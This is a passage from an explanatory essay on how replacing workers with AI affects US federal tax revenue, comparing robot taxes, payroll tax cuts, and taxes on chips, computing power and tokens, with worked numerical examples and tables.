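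The government collects $500 more, even if the claims handler never works again. At these rates, companies and their shareholders together pay 28 percent on added profit, while the taxes on the claims handler come to 23.5 percent of the cost of employing her. The total is the same whichever of the two companies makes the profit, so it would not change if the seller had a monopoly and charged $100,000 for the same service.

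But payroll tax pays for Social Security and much of Medicare, while corporate tax goes into the general budget. The two programs therefore lose nearly all of the $15,300 unless Congress replaces it. They later save a little, because someone who stops working earns a smaller pension.

### When does the government lose money?

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. In the right-hand column, the claims handler finds a new job at $85,000, which is 15 percent less than before. That is the midpoint of the estimates Acemoglu and colleagues cite, in which people who lose their jobs earn 5 to 25 percent less in the long run.

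| Assumption | Change in yearly revenue if she finds no job | If she finds a job at $85,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps the saving as profit | +$500 | +$22,000 |
| AI seller is abroad and owes no US tax | −$3,500 | +$18,000 |
| Shareholders are pension funds that owe no tax | −$5,700 | +$15,800 |
| AI costs $100,000 because it needs more chips, power and staff | −$9,900 | +$11,600 |
| Insurer passes half the saving to customers | −$10,400 | +$11,100 |
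| Insurer passes on the whole saving | −$21,300 | +$200 |
| Insurer passes on the whole saving and the seller is abroad | −$25,300 | −$3,800 |

The revenue loss depends most on whether prices fall. Once competing insurers buy the same AI, they will probably have to cut their premiums. Households then keep the $77,650, and the federal government doesn't tax it because it has no general tax on spending. If the customers are businesses, the government recovers some of the money by taxing their profits. The government would lose the same $21,300 if a nonprofit hospital replaced a clerk and kept the whole saving, because the hospital owes no tax on its surplus.

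The fourth row is the worst outcome for the economy, because the AI costs as much as the claims handler's salary and the insurer saves only the $7,650 of employer payroll tax. Acemoglu and colleagues call this kind of replacement "so-so automation" because it displaces workers while adding little to productivity. A Tax Foundation critique, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, objects that this account leaves out the productive work people can do once a machine takes over their old task. In the example, that other work is worth $21,500 a year to the government.

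So if she finds a new job, revenue is higher than before in every row but the last. If she doesn't, the government may also have to support her. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that each person out of work cost the public about $4,900 a year between 2010 and 2016.

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) simulate the whole economy using two of the same distinctions: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether companies sell AI at cost or at a monopoly price. They consider a case in which AI replaces all workers and a transition in which it displaces 10 percent, and conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. They single out the loss of high-income jobs, which makes sense because people paid more than the claims handler owe income tax at higher rates.

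Monopoly pricing helps the government only if it can tax the monopolist. If a seller in Singapore charged the insurer $100,000, nearly all the profit would go abroad. The government would then lose about $23,000 a year if the claims handler found no other job.

### How heavily does the law tax labor and capital?

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent and that the rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s. The labor rate is based on the difference between what an employer spends on a worker and what the worker gets, most of which is payroll and income tax. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, but workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents, so the estimate treats the other 35 cents as a kind of tax. Including the public benefits that people give up by working raises the labor rate to 33.5 percent.

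The estimate for capital measures how much tax reduces the return on a new investment. It starts with the corporate tax companies actually pay as a share of profit, adds taxes on shareholders and lenders, and allows for depreciation and interest deductions. The final figure averages separate calculations for different kinds of businesses and for debt and equity. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent, and faster depreciation accounted for about half of that fall. The rate then dropped to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law introduced full expensing.

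The 2025 law restored full expensing, so the 5 percent figure is probably a reasonable guide again. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 estimate for equipment, which Dynan and colleagues use, is similar, at about 6 percent. The rate on business structures, including the shell of a data center, will be around 21 percent after the next few years.

These low rates are compatible with the 28 percent in the worked example because the Congressional Budget Office's figures are for investments that earn only the normal return. The insurer's saving is extra profit that required no new investment, so expensing doesn't shelter it. But as competition turns that profit into lower prices, the main capital income left is the normal return on the seller's chips, which the government hardly taxes. The gap between labor and capital tax rates may therefore reduce revenue more in later years than when the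 insurer first makes the switch.

In a comment published with the 2020 paper, the economist Eric Zwick worried that its method can make the tax rate on capital look too low, because faster depreciation mainly postpones tax. He also cited studies in which companies that bought more equipment because of faster depreciation later spent more on wages. One study found that those companies hired more skilled workers but fewer unskilled ones. These studies are good evidence that spending on equipment and on workers has often risen together, but they predate AI agents.

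Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian think tank Cato in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the idea that the government undertaxes capital. Like Muresianu, he argues that firms deduct wages in full and that expensing only gives machines equal treatment. Both are right that the income tax gives the insurer little reason to prefer AI, since the insurer can deduct either the wages or the AI fee.

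The insurer can deduct both the claims handler's salary and the AI fee, but the government can still lose revenue when AI replaces her. She owes tax on her salary, whereas the AI seller first deducts what it spends on chips and electricity, so only half of the fee becomes profit or pay that the government can tax.

Michel accepts that employer payroll tax treats people and machines differently, but says it doesn't penalize hiring people, because workers bear most of it through lower pay. Even if they do, taxes on pay still put them at a disadvantage. The claims handler costs the insurer $107,650 and takes home $82,350. The insurer would choose an AI service at $95,000, even though she would do the job for less than that if neither of them owed tax on her pay.

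Michel also compares the top tax rates, which are 40.8 percent on labor and roughly 40 percent on corporate profit, including the tax shareholders pay. Few shareholders pay that much because, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) points out, people own much of their capital through retirement accounts and charitable endowments that protect it from tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that US households and the nonprofits serving them held only 37 percent of corporate equity directly in 2018, down from 58 percent in 1981.

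### The limit on labor taxes

Individual income tax raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). Payroll taxes raise about another third. The totals don't show how much of the income tax falls on wages. If the share is two thirds, labor provides roughly two thirds of federal revenue, rising to nearly three quarters if the share is four fifths.

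Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most revenue a labor tax could raise. If capital's share of income is α, labor's share is 1 − α, and a labor tax at rate t raises t × (1 − α) as a share of output. But a higher rate leads people to work less, which reduces output. The size of this effect depends on ε, the percentage by which hours rise when take-home pay per hour rises by 1 percent. In a simple model that holds the amount of capital fixed, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)), and that revenue is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)) as a share of output.

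The next table sets ε at 0.5. Its last column shows what a tax at today's effective rate of about 25.5 percent would raise.

| Capital's share of income | Rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output | Revenue at 25.5 percent, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

As capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the maximum revenue from taxing labor approaches zero, even though the government could then take almost all of each paycheck. Korinek and Lockwood put total US tax revenue at about a quarter of GDP. If capital received 90 percent of income, no tax on labor could raise that much.

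The result concerns shares of output, so labor taxes could still raise more dollars than they do now. If labor's share fell from 60 to 10 percent while output grew tenfold, total pay would rise by two thirds. The model takes capital's share as given, so it doesn't predict that the share will approach 100 percent.

### Did machines cause the fall in the labor share?

So far there is little sign that AI has reduced labor's share of income. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, reports that the share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022 but has not fallen since the release of ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure has reached a record low, partly because it doesn't exclude taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, as Prakken's does.

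Michel and Muresianu use net income, which also leaves out depreciation. Michel finds labor's share close to its long-run average of 69 percent, and Muresianu says it has stayed around 70 percent since 1940. The starting date matters, because employees' share was about 75 percent in the 1970s by DiSalvo and York's similar measure.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes new technology, argues instead in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the income labor lost went to housing and the self-employed. It says the share going to productive capital, such as machinery and software, did not increase. If that is right, a tax on machines would not address the cause of labor's loss.

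But a shift from wages to housing can reduce revenue just as a shift to machines can. The rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes counts as income in the national accounts, but the federal government doesn't tax it. The government taxes self-employment income much like wages, so it loses little revenue when income shifts from wages to self-employment. In the worked example, the loss also depends on who receives the money, not on why the labor share fell in the past. The historical objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI has already damaged the tax base, but it doesn't rule out future damage.

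### Can growth make up the difference?

ITIF calculates that tax revenue would shrink only if the labor share, which it puts at about 57 percent, dropped by 5 points within one year. The share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. A rough check gives a similar threshold of 4.7 points, assuming the government takes 25.5 percent of labor income and 10 percent of all other income, and the economy grows by 4 percent a year in dollar terms. With growth of 2 percent, a fall of 2.4 points would be enough.

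Constant revenue is a weak standard, however, because the cost of public services tends to rise with the economy. At the same tax rates, each percentage point of income that shifts from labor to capital costs the government about 0.16 percent of GDP, or nearly $50 billion a year. A one-point shift is manageable, but a 20-point shift would be a serious problem.

ITIF's stronger argument, in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), is that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market permanently. In the worked example, the AI processes the same claims as before, so most of the growth comes from whatever the claims handler does next. The growth objection succeeds in almost every case if she finds similar work, but otherwise it fails unless the savings remain as taxable profit.

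Dynan and colleagues estimate how faster growth would affect the federal debt. They compare four illustrative scenarios with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, in which the debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Added productivity growth per year | Reduction in workers | Who gets the added income | Reduction in debt by 2056, in points of GDP |
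|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth of earners | 49 |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth of earners | About 49 |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 |

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center write that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital. But in the paper's figures, the second and fourth scenarios are tied for the largest reduction in debt. The fourth has twice the added growth, but the government collects less from capital. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 10 percent on new investments that earn the normal return and 28 percent on existing assets and higher returns. They average these to get 19 percent, then lower that to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If the government instead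 taxed the added income at 25.9 percent, the average rate for the top fifth, debt would fall by 94 points, to about 81 percent of GDP.

Growth also raises revenue less than the table suggests. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, 30 points come from lower spending relative to GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Social Security, for instance, raises retirees' pensions in line with prices, so they fall behind when wages grow faster. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

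Other estimates also find that disruption could cancel about half of the fiscal benefit. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove 2026) describes a paper by Brookings and Federal Reserve economists in which more than half of a $2.2 trillion reduction in deficits by 2036 could disappear. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports a Yale Budget Lab estimate that AI could reduce deficits by 1.6 percent of GDP, or by 0.8 percent after allowing for labor market disruption and spending on displaced workers. A later Yale paper, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026), projects that rapid growth from AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. These are all net gains, so the simulations support the view that AI will probably improve the budget if it greatly speeds up growth.

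AI may not raise growth above what forecasters already expect. Muresianu thinks AI should reduce deficits if it adds to productivity, but notes that the Congressional Budget Office's forecast already includes productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year. If AI only helps the economy reach that rate, the official debt forecast would not improve.

The fourth scenario may also understate the revenue lost when AI replaces workers. Dynan and colleagues apply the low capital rate to the added income but don't estimate the loss when existing wages become capital income. They reason that this loss might be small if most displaced workers earn low wages and owe little income tax. But payroll tax alone takes 15.3 percent of a low-paid worker's salary, slightly more than the 15 percent they assume for capital, and the government would lose considerably more on a claims handler earning $100,000.

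## Should an employer pay tax on AI as if it were a worker?

A robot tax is a charge on an employer for using machines or AI in place of workers. Supporters want it to replace the tax revenue lost when AI takes over a claims handler's job and competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers. Many also want to slow automation. No national government appears to have enacted one. South Korea's "robot tax" only reduced an investment tax credit, and European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but didn't adopt it, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*.

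### Who would pay, and on what amount?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the idea famous in a 2017 interview. He said that the government taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, so it should tax a robot that does the same job "at a similar level". Morris (2017) reports in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* that the robot's owner or maker would pay the tax, and the money would help retrain workers. Gates did not say how officials would measure the robot's work.

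Gates renewed the proposal in an August 2026 essay and extended it to AI tokens. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates wants to target the tax so that it doesn't slow purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine cheaper. Those uses would be hard to separate from uses that replace workers, because an AI agent that handles a hospital's billing makes medicine cheaper by replacing clerks.

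Xavier Oberson, the Geneva tax scholar, suggested taxing employers on an "imputed" salary, an estimate of what they would have paid people to do the work. As Transformer explains, he took the idea from Switzerland, which taxes homeowners on the rent they save by living in their own homes. Swiss voters chose to abolish that tax in September 2025.

In 2018 the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider argued that tax should be neutral, meaning that it should not favor machines over people. Bogenschneider lists several of their options in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*: Congress could deny employers the deduction for machines that replace workers, give matching tax breaks to firms that employ people, or raise the corporate tax rate. He has since suggested to a senator's staff that Congress phase out the deduction for interest on money that firms borrow to invest in AI or robots.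 That would affect the owner of a data center much more than an insurer that rents its AI.

State legislators have preferred to charge for each lost job. The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would add a surcharge to a corporation's tax when technology replaces an employee's position. The surcharge would equal the state and local taxes on the employee's final-year wages, including the employee's own income tax. A Mississippi bill would charge employers with more than 50 employees up to $10,000 for each position that AI displaces, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025) would instead impose a surcharge of 2 percent of business income on certain corporations that use AI or have displaced more than a set number of employees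 with it.

A layoff tax would apply whatever the reason for the layoff. The United States already has a weak one, because states raise an employer's unemployment insurance tax after its former employees claim benefits. A Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis found that layoffs had a relatively small effect on the tax. In Florida, the rate runs from 0.1 to 5.4 percent, but only on the first $7,000 of each employee's pay. The tax can rise by at most $371 a year for each employee who remains, and an employer that replaced its entire staff would have no payroll left to tax.

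Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report he commissioned from the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee as its ranking member. The report calls for large corporations to pay a "direct excise tax" on AI and automation technologies but gives no rate or unit of measurement. His Senate office described the same proposal as a tax on "corporations that replace workers with machines". These are different taxes, because a corporation that bought robots and kept all its workers would owe the first but not the second.

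The same report proposes ending fast write-offs for equipment and estimates that this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Since fast write-offs mostly postpone tax, much of that sum would be tax that companies would pay sooner, not extra tax.

The table applies the proposals to an employer that replaces the $100,000 claims handler with a $30,000 AI service.

| Proposal | Who pays | Charge | What officials have to measure |
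|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | The robot's owner or maker | About $25,300 a year at her current tax rates | The value of the robot's work |
| Oberson | The employer | The same, if her salary is the benchmark | What people would have earned |
| Denied deduction | The employer | $6,300 a year | Spending on AI that replaces workers |
| New York Assembly bill | The corporation | Roughly $5,500, once | Her final year's taxes, and whether technology took her position |
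| Mississippi bill | Employers with more than 50 employees | Up to $10,000 | Whether AI displaced the position |
| Florida's unemployment tax | The employer | At most $371 a year per remaining employee | Benefits that former employees claim |
| Sanders | Large corporations | Not specified | Not specified |

Insurers might not owe the surcharge in the New York Assembly bill. The surcharge applies to corporations that owe the state's general franchise tax, and New York taxes insurers under a different part of its code.

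### What a tax on an imputed salary would do

Oberson's charge would raise the cost of the AI service from $30,000 to $55,300. The insurer would still replace the claims handler, because she costs it $107,650.

The charge would change the insurer's decision only if the AI service cost between $82,350, the worker's take-home pay, and $107,650. The best argument for the proposal is that it would prevent "so-so automation" in that range.

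The charge's effect on revenue depends on who keeps the saving. If the insurer passes all of it on to customers and the claims handler finds no other job, the government loses $21,300 a year without the charge and gains about $4,000 with it. If the insurer keeps the saving as profit, the government already collects slightly more than the $25,300 it received when she worked there. The charge would raise that total to about $44,000, even if the insurer could deduct it. A tax of this size therefore makes sense only after competition has brought prices down.

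Denying the deduction would lead to a similar decision. If the insurer could deduct wages but not AI, it would choose the AI service only if it cost less than about $85,000. The extra tax would also be easier to calculate, because officials could start from an invoice. But a nonprofit hospital or a company with no taxable profit would not pay it.

The imputed salary is much harder to calculate. Oberson has described it both as the pay displaced workers would have received and as the pay people would receive for equivalent work. Arguing against Gates's tax, the economist Varoufakis (2017) imagines a driver named Ken who loses his job to a robot harvester. Officials know Ken's last salary when the robot arrives, but ten years later they can only guess what he would be earning.

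Basing the tax on equivalent human work leads to absurd results when AI does something nobody would have paid people to do. Say the insurer spends $50,000 to have AI agents reread a million old claims for errors. At 20 minutes a claim and $50 an hour, people would have cost about $16.7 million, and a 25.3 percent tax on that would be $4.2 million. The insurer would skip the review and leave the errors uncorrected, and the government would collect nothing.

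### Why economists usually oppose taxes on inputs

The standard objection to taxing machines comes from the production-efficiency theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under the theorem, a government should not tax the inputs that firms use in production, even if it wants to redistribute income, provided it can fully tax any pure profit and set a separate tax rate on everything households buy and sell, including each kind of labor.

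For example, a robot tax might raise claims handlers' pay relative to programmers' pay. A government with a separate tax rate for each occupation could produce the same take-home pay by taxing claims handlers less and programmers more. Firms would still use the cheapest mix of people and machines, so there would be more output to share than under the robot tax. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the related argument that AI services people consume are a better target for tax than AI that firms use as productive capital.

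In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on their occupation. If a claims handler and a plumber both earn $60,000, the IRS can't charge the claims handler less because of their job. The economist Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that taxing production can be worthwhile under this constraint. A robot tax leads firms to use fewer robots, which raises demand for the workers whom robots replace. If those workers are badly paid, the tax narrows the pay gap before income tax applies. The government can then rely less on redistributive income taxes, which weaken high earners' incentive to work.

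A small tax on AI can change relative pay at little cost. If firms spend S on AI, and their purchases fall by e percent when the price rises by 1 percent, a tax at rate t wastes roughly ½ × e × t² × S. With $100 billion of spending and e equal to 1, a 2 percent tax wastes about $20 million, while a 20 percent tax wastes about $2 billion. The higher tax wastes 100 times as much but changes relative pay only about ten times as much, so a low rate can be worth its cost even when a high rate isn't.

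### How large should the tax be?

Economists who have tried to calculate the best rate find that it is low, and some find that it is zero.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) models an economy with routine and non-routine jobs. Robots take over routine tasks and make non-routine workers more productive. Young people can choose which kind of job to train for, but older routine workers can't switch. In this model, the best policy is to tax robots while those older workers are still working, at about 5 percent in the first decade and less than 1 percent by the third, and to end the tax once they retire. A permanent tax would keep pay in routine jobs high and attract young people into work that machines do better.

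Even a temporary robot tax may not be the best remedy for inequality. Another version of *Should Robots be Taxed?* finds that a robot tax and a more progressive version of today's income tax can reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. A redesigned income tax reduces inequality with a smaller loss.

*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) models an economy in which routine workers are in the middle of the pay scale. A robot tax raises their pay, which narrows the gap with people above them but widens the gap with people below, so the best policy can be a tax or a subsidy. Thuemmel finds that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax is best once they become cheap. Taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost no benefit, because adjusting the income tax achieves most of the gain. In an earlier version, Thuemmel (2018) found that the best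 US tax was positive and became negligible as robots got cheaper. Because the two versions give different results as robot prices fall, legislators shouldn't put much weight on the exact rate in either.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They derive formulas for the best tax and use evidence on how robots have affected the pay of different groups to calculate a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because the rate depends on how additional robots change relative pay.

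Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero because taxing robots harms long-run investment. They compare economies that have finished adjusting to automation, so their result is consistent with a temporary tax that ends once today's workers in routine jobs retire.

At 3.7 percent, the tax on the $30,000 AI service would be $1,110 a year, less than a twentieth of the tax on an imputed salary. The models therefore give little support to taxing AI like a worker, but there are several reasons not to apply them mechanically to AI agents.

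Most of the evidence concerns industrial robots, which have mainly replaced low- and middle-paid workers. If AI instead reduces the pay of lawyers and programmers, it narrows some pay gaps, and the reasoning used to support a robot tax could support a subsidy for AI. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) concludes that any fixed policy is too fragile while nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, made a similar objection to Gates in 2017, warning that a robot tax would reduce hiring and wage growth where robots complement workers.

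Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a richer economy can "afford a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. This is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than the models produce, since in them a job is mostly a source of income. The models also cover how to redistribute income efficiently, but not how to replace payroll tax revenue after a large fall in wages. However, neither point is a reason to choose a tax on employers who replace workers over a broader tax that would raise the same amount.

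### Three hard cases

Even a small robot tax needs a legal definition of what employers owe it on.

The New York Assembly bill defines technology to include "computer applications", so an employer could owe the surcharge for replacing a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet. This treats spreadsheets and AI consistently, since the bookkeeper loses her job either way. But it would extend a tax on AI to office software, including programs that firms have used for 40 years. *Navigating the future of work* (Ahn, 2024) instead proposes taxing companies that deploy AI or robots capable of autonomous decision-making. This excludes the spreadsheet, but it also gives an employer a reason to have one person click "approve" on each of an AI agent's decisions, so that the agent doesn't count as autonomous.

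An insurer with ten programmers finds that five can do the same work with an AI coding assistant. The assistant replaces five people and makes the other five twice as productive. If the insurer dismisses five programmers, it owes a displacement levy on five positions. If it keeps all ten and produces twice as much software, it owes nothing, although it uses twice as much AI. If five people leave over two years and the insurer doesn't replace them, it avoids a layoff tax and can probably argue that it displaced no one.

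Officials would have to rely largely on the employer to say why it cut the jobs. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, told shareholders that it was cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI, according to the National Law Review. He would have been less likely to say so if doing so had cost the company $10,000 a position, or about $40 million. Employees may not know the reason either. In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause. Gallup noted that this figure could understate AI's indirect effects, since employers don't always describe a reorganization as AI-driven.

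Suppose two founders start a firm that processes claims with AI agents and never hires anyone. The firm has displaced no employees of its own, so it owes nothing under either the New York Assembly bill or the Mississippi bill, and it can undercut an established contractor that pays a levy for each position it automates. If the contractor then loses customers and dismisses its staff, it can truthfully attribute the dismissals to competition, so it owes nothing for those jobs. The levy would mostly fall on employers that automated early and still had workers to replace.

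Participants in KPMG's roundtable mentioned a charge based on profit per employee. It would apply to the start-up, but also to a landlord or a company that owns patents, and a firm could reduce it by hiring low-paid staff it didn't need. Oberson's tax on equivalent work would apply to the start-up too, but officials would have no former payroll to use as a benchmark.

Recent federal proposals would tax technology companies instead of employers, so officials would not have to decide whether a particular worker lost her job to a particular program. Representative Greg Casar would tax AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would use tech taxes to address job losses.

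### Cutting payroll tax instead

Congress could also treat people and machines more equally by cutting payroll tax. If it abolished the tax and the claims handler's salary stayed at $100,000, she would cost the insurer that amount and take home $90,000. The range of prices at which the insurer would choose AI only because of tax would shrink from $25,300 to $10,000. If employers cut pay or gave smaller raises, she would benefit less, but the range would shrink by about as much.

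Nobody would have to define AI or prove why a job disappeared. The spreadsheet, the coding assistant and the start-up would need no special rules, and the start-up would have slightly more reason to hire people.

Bogenschneider complains that economists leave payroll taxes out of their efficiency calculations because they assume that workers get the money back in benefits. He is partly right. Medicare doesn't give better coverage to people who have paid more, and Social Security gives well-paid workers only a small increase in their pension for each extra dollar of tax. Much of the claims handler's payroll tax therefore discourages employment just as income tax does.

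The problem with cutting payroll taxes is the lost revenue, because they raise more than four times as much as the corporate income tax. Even if corporate profits didn't change, Congress would have to tax them at about 115 percent to replace all the payroll tax revenue, or at about 68 percent to replace half of it.

Smaller cuts are feasible. Congress lowered the employee's Social Security tax by 2 percentage points in 2011 and 2012 and made up the program's loss from general revenue. Congress could also exempt the first $20,000 of each worker's pay from payroll tax. For about 160 million workers, this would cost up to $490 billion a year. The exemption would halve the payroll tax on a $40,000 job but cut the tax on the claims handler's job by only a fifth.

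If the AI service cost $30,000, neither a payroll tax cut nor Oberson's charge would save her job. The tax cut could help her find another one, because other employers would also pay less tax for hiring her. But if Congress abolished payroll tax and she found a job at $85,000, the government would collect about $8,500 in tax on her pay, compared with $21,500 under current law.

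## Should governments tax chips, computing power or tokens?

A robot tax is hard to collect because officials have to work out why a job disappeared. A tax on AI itself only requires them to measure how much AI a company makes, buys or uses, so it would apply to a start-up that never hired anyone as well as to an insurer that dismisses its claims handlers. Most proposals would tax chips, computing power or tokens.

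### Three things to measure

Chips, computing power and tokens are sold at different stages. Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company, the cloud company rents computing time to an AI developer, and the developer sells tokens to the insurer.

| Base | Who would pay | What officials would measure | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip importers and data center owners | Number or price of chips sold | Build data centers abroad, keep old chips longer, or buy chips just outside the legal definition |
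| Computing power | Data center owners, or developers that rent from them | Operations, hours, price or electricity | Run models abroad, or stop renting and build their own data center |
| Tokens | AI developers or their customers | Number of tokens or the price charged | Redefine the token, buy from abroad, or run a free model on their own servers |

Chips are the easiest to count, because a few companies design nearly all of them and most cross a border before anyone uses them. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips, though it exempted those meant for American data centers. The difficulty is defining which chips to tax. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's fastest chips in 2022, the company designed slower ones for China that stayed within the limits, and it could respond to a tax in the same way.

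A 10 percent tax on the insurer's $10 million of servers would be $1 million, or $790,000 after the insurer deducts it. That is nearly three times what the insurer gains from expensing the servers. Many states could collect something similar without a new tax by ending their sales-tax exemptions for data centers.

Computing power is harder to measure. Engineers count operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs, but an operation is not a fixed amount of work, because a chip can do more of them per second with less precise numbers. Electricity is a cruder measure, but utilities already meter it. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge large data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. The tax on a chip that draws one kilowatt around the clock would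 be about $88 a year, very little next to a purchase price that can exceed $30,000.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, set out what a workable base needs. Officials must be able to verify it from records, and it must match the purpose of the tax. If the purpose is to change behavior, the taxpayer must also be able to reduce it. By these tests each base has a gap:

- A tax on tokens reaches people and firms that use AI but misses most of the work of developing a model, which happens before there is anything to sell.
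- A tax on purchases of computing reaches both, but a large company can avoid it by building its own data center. A government could tax companies' internal use too, but only by quantity, because nobody pays a price.
- A tax on data centers' electricity covers everything, including a bank's ordinary records. Separating out the AI would be difficult, and the tax falls on the data center's owner, who may or may not pass it on.

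Faivre and Cen suggest combining several taxes to close the gaps. That would work, but it would tax some AI services two or three times.

### Which are taxes on capital?

Korinek and Lockwood sort AI taxes by whether they apply to a stock or a flow, as the economist Brian Albrecht explains in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Chips and data centers are a stock, so taxing them is a tax on capital. Tokens are a flow of services, and the effect of taxing them depends on who buys them.

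A tax on chips discourages marginal investments and takes only a small part of the economic rent from very profitable ones. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Suppose a firm needs an 8 percent return and is considering $10 million of chips that will bring in $10.8 million a year later and then be worthless. Leaving income tax aside, a 10 percent chip tax raises the cost to $11 million. The chips would then have to bring in $11.88 million, so the firm cancels the purchase. If the chips would have brought in $20 million, the firm still buys them and pays the same $1 million in tax.

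A person who pays $240 a year for a chatbot is a final consumer, so a 10 percent token tax costs her $24 and works like a sales tax. An insurer that spends $30,000 on AI to process claims would pay $3,000, but this is a tax on a business input, which governments should avoid according to the production-efficiency theorem.

Taxes on inputs can also pile up. Suppose the insurer buys its AI agents from a software company, which pays a developer $10,000 for tokens and charges the insurer $30,000. If a 10 percent tax applies to both sales and the software company passes on the first $1,000, the second tax is $3,100. The total is $4,100, or nearly 14 percent of the $30,000 price. If the developer and the software company merged, the total would be $3,000, so the tax gives them a reason to merge.

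Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business customers. Albrecht replies that the result is just a sales tax on AI services for consumers. He is right, and the tax would be a small one. The exemption also limits what the tax can do about lost wages, because an insurer would pay no tax on the AI that replaces its claims handlers, while a student would pay tax on help with her homework. Without the exemption, the tax would be closer to a robot tax, but it would apply whether or not anyone lost a job.

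### Does computing power last as a tax base?

Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center object that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds a year. At a charge of $100,000 per 10²⁴ operations, a developer that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model would owe $6 million. Training an equally capable model would incur a tax of $2 million a year later and about $670,000 after two years.

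A tax on large training runs alone could lose revenue even faster. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Congress taxed training runs above the same threshold, a developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model would owe the tax, but one that matched the model a year later with about 7 × 10²⁵ would owe nothing.

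More efficient training does much less damage to a tax on all computing spending. Developers can use the savings to run more experiments and serve more customers, so total spending can keep growing even as a model of a given quality costs less to train. Gordon and Patel's objection therefore counts against taxing individual training runs but not necessarily against taxing computing in general.

### A fixed charge or a percentage?

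A government could tax tokens at a fixed amount per million, as it taxes gasoline by the gallon, or at a percentage of their price. The two taxes can start out equal but soon differ greatly if token prices change.

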